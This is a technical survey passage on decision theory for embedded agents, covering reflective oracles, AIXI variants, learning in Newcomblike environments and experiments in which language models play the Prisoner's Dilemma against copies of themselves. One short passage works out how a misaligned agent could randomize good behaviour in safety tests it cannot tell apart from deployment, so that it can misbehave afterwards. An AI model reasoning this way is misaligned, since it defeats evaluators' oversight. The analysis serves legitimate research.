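A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself prints 1 with a probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would make the program always print 0, and always answering no would make it always print 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program printed 1 with a probability of 0.3.

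The oracle also needs a rule for programs that may never finish. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns 1 a fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and assigns the remaining probability to 0, so the two add up to 1. Without an oracle, the probabilities may not add up to 1 when an agent predicts its actions and percepts together.

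An agent can use the oracle to measure a probability by binary search, comparing it first with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The agent never has to run the program it is predicting, so two agents can predict each other without an infinite regress of simulations.

The oracle also helps the agent choose between actions. Let $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ be the expected rewards of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that prints 1 with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}[1 + V(a) - V(b)]$ and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action $a$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random. The agent needs the oracle because it could never determine, just by refining its estimates, whether two values were exactly equal or very slightly different.

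### Why a consistent oracle exists

For the contrary program above, the oracle can answer consistently. As the oracle's probability of answering yes rises from 0 to 1, the program's probability of printing 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so at some point it equals 1/2. A complete oracle has to answer infinitely many questions consistently at once, including questions about programs that query it about each other.

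Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that this is possible. Any assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers determines how every program behaves, which in turn determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is an assignment that is correct about the behaviour it produces. At the threshold, the oracle may give any mixture of yes and no, so the correct answers never jump between yes and no, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such assignment exists.

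Their proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues supplied a search procedure that builds one in stages. At stage $k$, it considers answers to only the first $k$ questions, with probabilities rounded to a finite grid. It runs the relevant programs for $k$ steps and rejects any set of answers that their outputs already contradict. It then extends a remaining set to the next question and a finer grid, and backtracks if every extension is rejected. Since a complete reflective oracle exists, rounded versions of it pass every stage, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search eventually settles on an answer to each question.

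This makes the oracle limit-computable. Given enough time, a computer can approximate its answers arbitrarily closely, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. The result also means that a reflective oracle can't replace a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer to a question about that program, and then make the answer wrong.

There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree about ties and about programs that never finish.

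### The grain-of-truth results

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to widen AIXI's prior. Their class of environments contains every program that may consult the oracle, with any missing probability filled in. The class also contains the weighted average of its environments, as well as worlds with agents that plan using this average. The matching class of policies includes every computable policy and the best policies under any prior that a program can approximate from below.

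A grain of truth guarantees accurate predictions only about what happens under the agent's actual behaviour. An agent that wrongly believes a certain door leads to disaster may never open it and so never discover the mistake. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The agent then explores enough that, in any computable world with several such agents, even one whose rules they don't know at first, the probability that a given agent is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of its best reply to the others approaches 1. When every agent is within this margin, their policies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

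Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They note that the earlier paper neither stated nor proved a fully correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, repeat it forever and simply maximize expected reward. They prove that such players come to behave almost as in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

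This may seem to contradict earlier impossibility theorems. One of them concerns matching pennies, in which two players each show a side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. A predictable player will lose, so both should randomize evenly. But a player who maximizes expected reward has a reason to randomize only if both sides have exactly equal value, and adding a tiny random amount to each reward would rule out exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it excludes almost all of these adjustments. They add that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities in a way that makes the two values exactly equal.

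Another theorem assumes that every random policy in the class can be imitated by a deterministic one that only takes actions the random policy might take. The class contains a policy that breaks this assumption. At step $t$, it queries the oracle for what the $t$-th program on a list would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy is somewhere on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that this policy never takes.

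All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that models itself, or perhaps for members of a common culture. The theorems apply even if the real world contains no oracle, as long as the class includes the real world.

### Random choices in an updateless AIXI

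With a reflective oracle, AIXI's prior can include worlds that contain copies of the agent. But the agent still conditions on everything it has seen, and its action is still an input from outside. To make it updateless, a designer could let each program in the prior query the agent's policy on any series of observations and then pick the policy with the highest $V(\pi)$, as in UDT1.1.

This search resembles a game with one player for each possible series of observations, in which all players receive the same payoff. The best deterministic policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game, since no player can improve on it alone. But other equilibria can be worse, as with the stable policies described earlier, and finding the best one can be very hard. For example, a program might let each player set one variable in a large logic puzzle and reward them all for every condition that the variables satisfy.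 No known algorithm solves all puzzles of this kind efficiently. The designer therefore can't rely on an oracle that guarantees an equilibrium but not the best one.

The more basic trouble concerns randomness. A reflective oracle randomizes separately each time a program consults it, so two copies of the agent with the same observation can give different answers. In the three-program example, suppose the agent answers 1 with probability $q$. If each call draws its answer separately, P2 pays only when both draws come out as 1:

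$$V_{\text{separate}}(q) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - q) + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 4q^2 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 2$$

If a single draw serves all the calls, the two answers in P2 always agree:

$$V_{\text{shared}}(q) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - q) + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 4q + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 2$$

For $q = 1/2$, separate draws are worth 0.5 and a shared draw is worth 0.625. A shared draw always gives the average of the values of the two deterministic policies (0.5 and 0.75 here), as in game theory when a player randomizes between two plans.

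An agent that could choose freely would avoid the loss by always answering 1. Ties are a bigger problem because the oracle may randomize even when this lowers the agent's reward. Suppose a program calls the agent twice on the same observation and gives a reward of 1 if the answers match. Always answering 0 and always answering 1 both earn 1. But if the oracle breaks the tie with a separate coin flip in each call, the agent earns only 1/2 on average.

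The natural fix is to draw a complete deterministic policy first and use it everywhere. But such a policy contains an answer to every possible series of observations, so writing it down could take infinitely many bits. The designer might instead draw each answer when a program first needs it and keep it in a cache. This works if the programs finish their calculations. Because some might not finish, the agent asks the oracle about their output without running them, and the cached answers are not carried over to the next turn. If those answers fit into a number of bits that the agent can calculate in advance, it can recover them with further questions to the oracle. But some programs have a positive chance of making infinitely many calls in a single turn, and no known method keeps later answers consistent with earlier ones in that case.

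Another proposal would change the oracle so that it draws one complete list of answers, with a definite 0 or 1 for every program, and uses that list for every question. For consistency, the probability of drawing a list that gives 0 for a program would have to equal the probability that the program prints 0 when it consults a list drawn in this way. The usual fixed-point theorem requires the set of possible distributions over lists to be compact, which roughly means that every sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The attempt to prove that such an oracle exists stopped at this requirement, on the grounds that the set isn't compact when there are infinitely many programs.

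That diagnosis seems too pessimistic, because the space of distributions over infinite bit sequences is compact under weak convergence. But a proof using this compactness would still have to show that one drawn list per run gives the agent enough information to compare policies. The fixed-point argument works for finitely many players with finitely many moves, which covers the three-program example but not an average over all programs.

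### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Other designs don't choose a whole policy at once. The agent picks only its next action and predicts what it will do later. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), call their version Self-AIXI. It has one set of beliefs about its environment, which it updates on percepts, and another about its own policy, which it updates on its actions. If $\xi$ is its prediction of the environment and $\zeta$ its prediction of itself, then after history $h$ it takes the action

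$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$ is the expected reward from taking $a$ now and behaving as $\zeta$ predicts afterwards. Each choice is at least as good as the behaviour that the agent expected of itself. As it learns to predict these improved choices, its forecasts of later reward improve as well.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible. They didn't show that this holds for any interesting class of policies, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using reflective oracles. The second assumption limits how far the agent can misjudge the value of actions it doesn't normally take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it usually holds, while Wyeth objects that it comes close to assuming the conclusion. In a small set of experiments,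 a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

Wyeth's own design, self-reflective AIXI, predicts actions and percepts together, like joint AIXI. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, conditional on its history and on taking that action. A reflective oracle can compute this policy, so the policy is among the agent's hypotheses and the agent learns to predict itself. Wyeth shows that if self-reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI use the same reflective oracle, the probabilities they assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

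Wyeth also asks what would happen if such an agent read its own source code. It would become almost certain of its next action, so it would have to judge the alternatives by conditioning on events it considers nearly impossible, as in the five-and-ten problem. The calculation never divides by zero, because the prior gives every finite history positive probability. Whether the agent would still judge its alternatives sensibly is an open question.

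In the "sink or swim" example, an excellent swimmer won't enter the water, which shows how these judgments can go wrong. Wyeth's theorem about self-trust was supposed to rule this out for an agent in a deterministic environment, if the agent gives a high enough probability to the correct account of the environment and its own policy. The theorem is now marked "currently broken". Its proof assumed that the agent correctly values actions it doesn't take, but the agent may undervalue them.

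For example, suppose the agent is 99% confident in the correct account of itself, which predicts that it will stay. Nearly all of the remaining 1% goes to a hypothesis in which it jumps in and sinks. As before, staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. When the agent considers jumping, it conditions on an action that the correct account rules out, so only the other 1% matters. It concludes that it would drown if it jumped, so it stays, as the correct account predicted. Making the 1% smaller doesn't help, because conditioning on jumping still removes the correct account. This example seems to meet the theorem's conditions, which supports Wyeth's own doubt that the theorem is true as stated. He suggests that special "cooperative" oracles might repair it.

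### Cooperation between similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues develop joint prediction into a theory of how similar agents behave towards each other. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which describes both the agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$. They measure how closely a universe ties the two together by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

where $w$ is the agent's prior. For example, if the policy and the environment each have a prior probability of 1/8, but the two occur together with probability 1/16, then $S$ is 2 bits. The upper limit on the agent's total prediction error falls by the same amount, from 6 bits to 4. The actual error in a particular universe might not fall, but averaged over the prior, an agent that takes such connections into account never predicts worse than one that ignores them.

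If $S$ is zero for every universe, these agents behave exactly like ordinary agents that treat their actions as outside inputs. Otherwise, they treat their own actions as evidence about what other agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues introduce two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, all agents also share one account of how their policies depend on each other, which they use to judge actions that nobody takes.

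An embedded equilibrium differs most clearly from a Nash equilibrium when an agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its exact copy. Suppose both players believe that they will both cooperate, except for a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ that they will both defect. Under this belief, if one player defects, the other must be defecting too. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so both cooperate, and this remains true as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. This result depends on what the players believe about the unlikely case. If they instead assigned probability $\varepsilon$ to one defecting while the other cooperates, defecting would be worth 3 to the defector, and mutual cooperation would no longer be stable. In an embedded equilibrium, the shared account determines which belief is right, and that account has to come from nature or a designer.

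Agents can also learn that they are alike. In another example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gives a prior probability of $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and $1 - \alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let $m_k$ be the share of that distribution belonging to policies that would defect for the first $k$ rounds against a defector. A history of $k$ mutual defections requires one such policy if the players are copies and two if they aren't. The probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

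$$\frac{\alpha\, m_k}{\alpha\, m_k + (1 - \alpha)\, m_k^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\, m_k}$$

With the usual payoffs, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent player. The agents therefore start to cooperate when the probability that the opponent is a copy exceeds 1/2, which happens when $\alpha > m_k / (1 + m_k)$.

Suppose that policies that always defect against a defector make up 10% of the distribution, and that each round of defection rules out half of the other policies that remain. Then $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the agents defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, they never cooperate, because $m_k$ stays above 0.1, so the threshold stays above 0.09. A simplicity prior gives extra weight to universes with similar agents, so it favours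 a large $\alpha$.

The general theorem is weaker than this example. If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every history some probability, then in repeated games the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. The equilibrium need not be cooperative, and constant mutual defection is also possible. Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth with either a reflective oracle or their own alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists. This inductor is a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can query.

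### How far each design is updateless

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes a strict standard for updatelessness, under which the agent should keep every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, given the chance. Supporters of UDT disagree about how early that time should be. On the strongest view, it is before anyone built the agent.

Counterfactual mugging is a convenient test. The table covers the version in which Omega predicts the agent by studying its code, so an agent that sees tails has no reason to suspect it is in a simulation.

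| Design | What it conditions on before acting | Does it pay after tails? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Percepts | No |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts for the environment, actions for its own policy | No |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts together | No |
| The agents of Meulemans and colleagues | Actions and percepts together | No |
| Updateless AIXI | Nothing | Yes, but its definition is incomplete |

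The agents that learn from their own actions can cooperate with copies of themselves because they reason evidentially after an update, but this reasoning doesn't lead them to pay Omega. Meulemans and colleagues deliberately left out theories that choose whole policies. They found these theories hard to formalize for long sequences of decisions and not closely related to current AI models, which predict one step at a time.

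Updating does no harm in the three-program example, where every copy sees the same observation. An agent of this kind would also answer 1 if it received the rewards as percepts and knew that P2's two calls agree.

An updateless agent depends more on its prior when copies see different things, as the No-mega example shows. The grain-of-truth theorems rely on updating, which lets evidence gradually correct a poor prior. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* points out that an updateless agent can't rely on this correction.

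## What learning algorithms do when their environment runs copies of them

The ideal agents in the preceding sections choose a policy by working out what would happen under each one. Most reinforcement learners instead start with an arbitrary policy, try actions, and change the policy in response to the rewards. If the environment runs several copies of such a learner, the reward for an action depends on what the learner already tends to do.

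### Gradient ascent in the three-program example

A designer could train a learner on the three-program example by running P1 in a quarter of all episodes, and P2 and P3 in an eighth each. Suppose that the learner answers 1 with probability $p$ and that each copy draws its answer separately. The expected reward per episode is the one calculated earlier for separate draws, and differentiating it gives the slope:

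$$V(p) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$
$$V'(p) = p - \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Gradient ascent moves $p$ in small steps in the direction that increases the reward. It moves towards "always 1" when $p$ is above 1/4 and towards "always 0" when $p$ is below 1/4. If each step is a tenth of the slope, a learner that starts at 0.3 reaches "always 1" after 29 steps, while one that starts at 0.2 reaches "always 0" after 17. The second learner then stays at "always 0", which is stable but earns 0.5 instead of the 0.75 that "always 1" earns.

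A learner that estimates the value of each answer has the same threshold. Suppose it credits every call with the full reward of the episode. Half of its calls come from P1 and half from P2, so answering 0 earns 0.5 on average and answering 1 earns $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4p = 2p$. Answering 1 therefore earns more only if $p$ is above 1/4. If the learner usually answers 0 and tries 1 at random in 10% of calls, it values answering 1 at 0.2 and keeps answering 0. If it tried 1 in 30% of calls, it would value answering 1 at 0.6 and switch.

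The thresholds agree because a small change in policy is worth the sum of its effects at each call, taken separately, which is also the reason behind Taylor's theorem. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this sum as the slope of expected reward. Here the sum over calls is 1/4 for answering 0 and $p$ for answering 1, and the difference is the slope above.

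$V(p)$ is the average over programs, with their original weights, that a UDT agent maximizes. Training can therefore produce an updateless policy in a learner that has no concept of a copy. But gradient ascent only compares neighbouring policies, so the outcome depends on where the learner starts. Starting at $p = 1/2$ is high enough here. If P2 ran the agent ten times and still gave a reward of 4 only when every answer was 1, the slope would be $5p^9 - \tfrac{1}{4}$, and the learner would have to start above about 0.72 to learn to answer 1. A UDT agent would still answer 1, because always answering 1 would still be worth 0.75 and the other deterministic policy 0.5. A learner that started too low would miss the better policy because gradient ascent searches locally, so its failure would not be evidence against UDT's recommendation.

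The threshold disappears if all copies share one random draw, because the slope is then 1/4 everywhere. If the training system instead treats the second of P2's calls as part of the environment, the threshold rises to 1/2, as it did for the agent that recognized only some of its copies.

### Environments that react to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of missed dependence in general. In one example, a self-driving car is tested by picking a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Careful driving looks better in this experiment because other drivers don't know which style the car is using. Once many careful cars are on the road and people know how they behave, drivers cut them off more often, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than the experiment suggested.

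In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process, the rewards and the next state can depend on the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions, as well as on the action it takes. Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who knows these probabilities. If the learner takes one box with probability $p$, she puts 10 in the opaque box with probability $p$, and the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box is worth $10p$ and taking both is worth $10p + 5$, so both boxes look better by 5 whatever the learner's policy. But the policy as a whole earns

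$$p \cdot 10p + (1 - p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p$$

which is highest when the learner always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues focus on value-based learners, which estimate a value for each action in each state and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy it converges to is ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that the policy stays as it is. Q-learning and Sarsa satisfy the accuracy condition if they keep exploring, use suitable learning rates and operate in an environment that responds continuously to the policy. The table compares the best policy with the ratifiable ones in the three-program example and in four of the environments Bell and colleagues discuss.

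| Environment | Rewards | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | As above | Always one box, worth 10 | Always two boxes, worth 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Learner and Death each pick one of two cities, with the same probabilities; 10 if the cities differ, otherwise 0 | Each city half the time, worth 5 | The same policy |
| Coordination game | Two copies each get 2 if both pick *a*, 1 if both pick *b*, otherwise 0 | Always *a*, worth 2 | Always *a*; always *b*, worth 1; *a* a third of the time, worth 0.67 |
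| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Against a copy: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −10 for a loss | Always the same move, worth 0 | Each move a third of the time, worth −3 |
| Three-program example | As above | Always 1, worth 0.75 | Always 1; always 0, worth 0.5; 1 a quarter of the time, worth 0.47 |

In Newcomb's problem and loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only ratifiable policy is the worst one available. But a learner that stops exploring can settle on any deterministic policy, because it may never discover that an action it has given up would earn more. It can end up taking one box, but only by luck.

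Ordinary policy-gradient methods, which Bell and colleagues left for later work, have the same weakness. They estimate the slope from recorded actions and rewards, so they miss the policy's effect on the predictor. In Newcomb's problem they would measure a slope of −5 where the true slope is +5. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for \$100 when a fair coin lands tails. If the learner pays with probability $p$ when asked, and Omega hands over \$10,000 with the same probability after heads, the policy is worth $4{,}950p$ dollars per episode. But the learner acts only after tails, when paying always loses money, so it measures a slope of −50 and learns to refuse. If Omega predicts by running the learner, and the training system records that run as one of the learner's own decisions, the measured slope becomes 4,950 and the learner learns to pay. An evolution strategy would learn to pay even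 without that record, because it compares whole policies.

An earlier experiment on Newcomb's problem seems to conflict with this result. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) reported that unmodified learning algorithms found the solution with the highest expected utility. The results may differ because the predictors foresee different things. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor foresees each action with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomize unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary learning task. Taking one box is then reliably followed by a higher reward, so a value-based learner takes one box.

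### Learning that never settles

A ratifiable policy exists in every continuous Newcomblike decision process, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In Death in Damascus, a learner that nearly always takes its highest-valued action can't settle on an even mixture of the two cities. It favours one city until it estimates that the other is safer, then switches. Death knows which city the learner currently favours, so the learner dies almost every time, even though it may visit each city equally often in the long run.

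Softmax learners choose actions at random, favoring those with higher estimated value, and become less random as a setting called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns a reward of 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Over at least 20,000 runs per cooling schedule, the learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

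Lowering a softmax learner's temperature slowly doesn't always make its policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but a softmax learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They prove that its policy almost surely never converges. A learner also seems not to converge in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. When it mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and an occasional paper wins. The learner therefore moves to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. In five runs with a learner that explored 1% of the time, these cycles kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never end. An agent that compared whole policies would always play the same move and draw every game.

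### Scoring whole policies

Bell and colleagues mention that an agent could avoid these failures by learning the expected reward as a function of the whole policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that scores policies this way in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), using the worst-case rule of infra-Bayesianism. The agent picks the policy with the highest guaranteed value from a list of candidates, including random ones. In a Newcomb's problem with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent box, it took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two boxes when it was below, which is optimal. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

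However, the designers supplied the complete table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms that comparing policies gives the right answer once someone has described how the environment depends on them. The agent did learn in another test, where one of two slot machines might occasionally cause a disaster, but that environment contained neither a copy of the agent nor a predictor. When almost all worlds in that test were safe, the agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian learner with an accurate prior.

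The designer could also build the comparison of policies into the reward. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximize a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which one describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. In the three-program example, an overseer who assumes that all calls give the same answer would assign a score of 0.5 to answer 0 and 0.75 to answer 1. These scores don't depend on $p$, so a simple learner would learn to answer 1 from any starting point that includes some exploration, provided the overseer had first found the copies.

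Even when every copy is marked, the best policy can be hard to compute. Tewolde and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. They tested several methods on 61 problems in which an agent forgets what it knew earlier. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but small problems. Gradient methods and regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past, guarantee only that no small change improves the policy. These methods found the best policy in every reported case where the solver had established what it was. In one larger random problem, however, the solver had not finished but had already found a policy worth 0.69, while gradient descent typically reached 0.55 and the other methods at most 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all their gradient and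 regret-matching methods end up arbitrarily far below the best value.

Some of these problems represent safety tests that the agent can't tell apart from real use. A misaligned agent gets 10 for bad behaviour after deployment and 1 for good behaviour, but nothing if it misbehaves in a test, because the tester then never deploys it. Suppose that it always faces $n$ tests and behaves well with probability $g$ each time. Its expected reward is

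$$g^n\,[\,g \cdot 1 + (1 - g) \cdot 10\,] = g^n(10 - 9g)$$

The agent's best policy is to behave well 56% of the time with one test, 74% of the time with two, and always with nine or more. The tests influence its behaviour after deployment because it has to use the same policy in tests and in deployment. They would not have this influence if the agent could recognize a test.

### Environments that simulate the learner

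An environment can also simulate how the learner would have acted after a different history. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. After each action, the environment runs the agent on the same history with every reward set to zero. The agent gets 1 if it would have acted the same way, and −1 otherwise. An agent that never reacts to rewards always scores 1. A learner that starts to ignore rewards because it noticed the pattern may still get −1, since its simulated copy sees only zeros, may never discover the pattern, and so may act differently. To choose well, the learner has to consider how its whole learning rule would behave, including on histories that never happened.

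*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* places the learning agent entirely inside its environment. The environment can simulate any algorithm, and each part of it changes according to the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent occupies a finite region, part of which stores its internal state while other parts serve as its input and output. If the agent's only contact with its surroundings is through its input, it is equivalent to an ordinary learner in a partly hidden environment. But the agent's memory is finite and the environment can always be larger, so there are patterns of behaviour the agent can't produce.

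The agent's objective, called interactivity, concerns its own behaviour and needs no outside reward. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given its past. If the future takes 100 bits to describe on its own and 30 bits given the past, interactivity is 70 bits. Endless repetition scores close to zero because it takes few bits to describe either way, and coin flips do too because the past doesn't help to predict them.

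Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the experiments used prediction errors instead. One predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the score is the frozen predictor's squared error minus the learning predictor's. If their errors at one step are 3 and 1, that step adds 9 − 1 = 8 to the score. An agent that stops learning scores zero because the two predictors are identical. The paper proves that the agent's capacity limits the best possible score and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

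In the experiment, the agent observed only its own previous actions. A policy made of several linear layers maintained its score by producing a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow only if it kept learning. Adding layers raised the score a lot, and widening them raised it slightly. A policy with the nonlinear ReLU units common in neural networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

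This result is about the difficulty of continual learning. The networks ran on ordinary hardware, not inside a simulated universe, and had no other copies to coordinate with. The proof that learning must continue is consistent with UDT's choice of a single policy, because a UDT policy specifies an action for every history and so can include all the learning the agent will ever do. The theorem applies to agents with too little memory to store such a policy.

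### Turing reinforcement learning

In 2019, Kosoy sketched Turing reinforcement learning, in which a learner can investigate programs by experiment. The learner is connected to a computer and can run any program on it for a limited time. Its prior includes the fact that a program gives consistent answers. Its hypotheses can use a program to describe part of the world. For example, one hypothesis might be that some physical process behaves as the program does.

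This allows the learner to reason before it observes. Suppose a short but slow program describes its environment, and a much longer program gives the same answers quickly. The learner can identify the short program from relatively few observations, but can't run it fast enough to act on its output. Finding the long program from observations alone would take far more data. With the computer, the learner can use its spare time to establish that the two programs agree, and then use the fast one.

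The same method could help an agent find copies of itself. In the version of the three-program example where P2 calls the rewritten function `B()`, a physicalist agent needed a hypothesis that `B()` matches its own algorithm. A Turing reinforcement learner could run both on many inputs and learn to expect the same outputs. Unlike a proof, such tests can't rule out a difference on an untested input, but Kosoy prefers them because she sees little connection between formal proof and earning rewards. To study agents that know each other's code, she would repeatedly pair learners for single games and show each the other's program, so that they learn from experience how to interpret code.

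Kosoy later combined this idea with infra-Bayesian physicalism. During training, a learning module runs experiments on a simulator and receives no observations from outside. It then writes a program for a controller, which deals with the physical world. The two are separated because a mistake in the physical world can be irreversible, while a failed calculation usually only wastes time. But an agent with a reward over computations might care about the experiments themselves, since running them changes which computations the universe contains. Under Kosoy's definition, the agent ignores these side effects so that it can experiment freely. This departs from maximizing the stated reward and, she accepts, from strict updatelessness.

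She suspects that such a learner would learn to act as functional decision theory recommends if predictors respond smoothly to its probabilities and it faces the problem often enough. In repeated counterfactual muggings where a mathematical fact serves as the coin, it would pay if each round used a new fact, but not if the same fact were reused indefinitely. The precise conditions remain an open question, and the definition sets a standard for learning algorithms but does not provide an algorithm that meets it.

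### Language models that know they are similar

Language models can also encounter copies of themselves when several users deploy the same system. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often when the similarity score was 80%, doing so in 70% of trials, and stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score. Each model played only ten trials per score, so the cooperation rates are rough.

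The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and then had to guess what it would do otherwise. Most models assumed it would defect. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperation is then better when the probability of a match is above 50%. If the other player would instead do the opposite, the threshold is the 75% calculated earlier. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player's choice as fixed.

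These models didn't learn to cooperate by playing against copies during the experiment, and their training text may have included arguments for cooperating with copies. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. A model's attitude towards a theory is weaker evidence of how it makes decisions than its behaviour across many unfamiliar problems would be.

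The experimenters also supplied the similarity score, so the models didn't have to identify their copies themselves. When five of the models were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as mostly meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. In another test, the models had to judge similarity themselves from another model's answers and explanations. They gave high scores even on a set of expert-level questions where the models' answers often differed. An ideal UDT agent would have to work out which other computations depend on its choice, and the models were least reliable at this step.

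## How other programs in the prior can change the agent's choice

In the three-program example, every other program gives zero reward. A real simplicity prior, however, gives weight to every program, including some that reward the agent for answers that are bad everywhere else. An agent that updates can discard many of these programs once it has evidence against them, but a UDT agent keeps them all at their original weights, so a single unlikely program can determine its policy.

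### A fourth program

Add a program P4 that is $k$ bits long and pays $R$ if the agent's policy answers 0. Its weight is $2^{-k}$, so the two policies now have the values

$$V(\text{always } 0) = 0.5 + 2^{-k} R$$
$$V(\text{always } 1) = 0.75$$

and the agent switches to 0 when $R$ exceeds $2^{k-2}$. For a 10-bit program, that is 256. Each extra bit doubles the reward that P4 has to offer, but this is little protection if rewards have no limit, since short programs can produce enormous numbers. If the designer caps rewards at 4, the most that P2 pays, P4 changes the choice only when $k$ is below 4.

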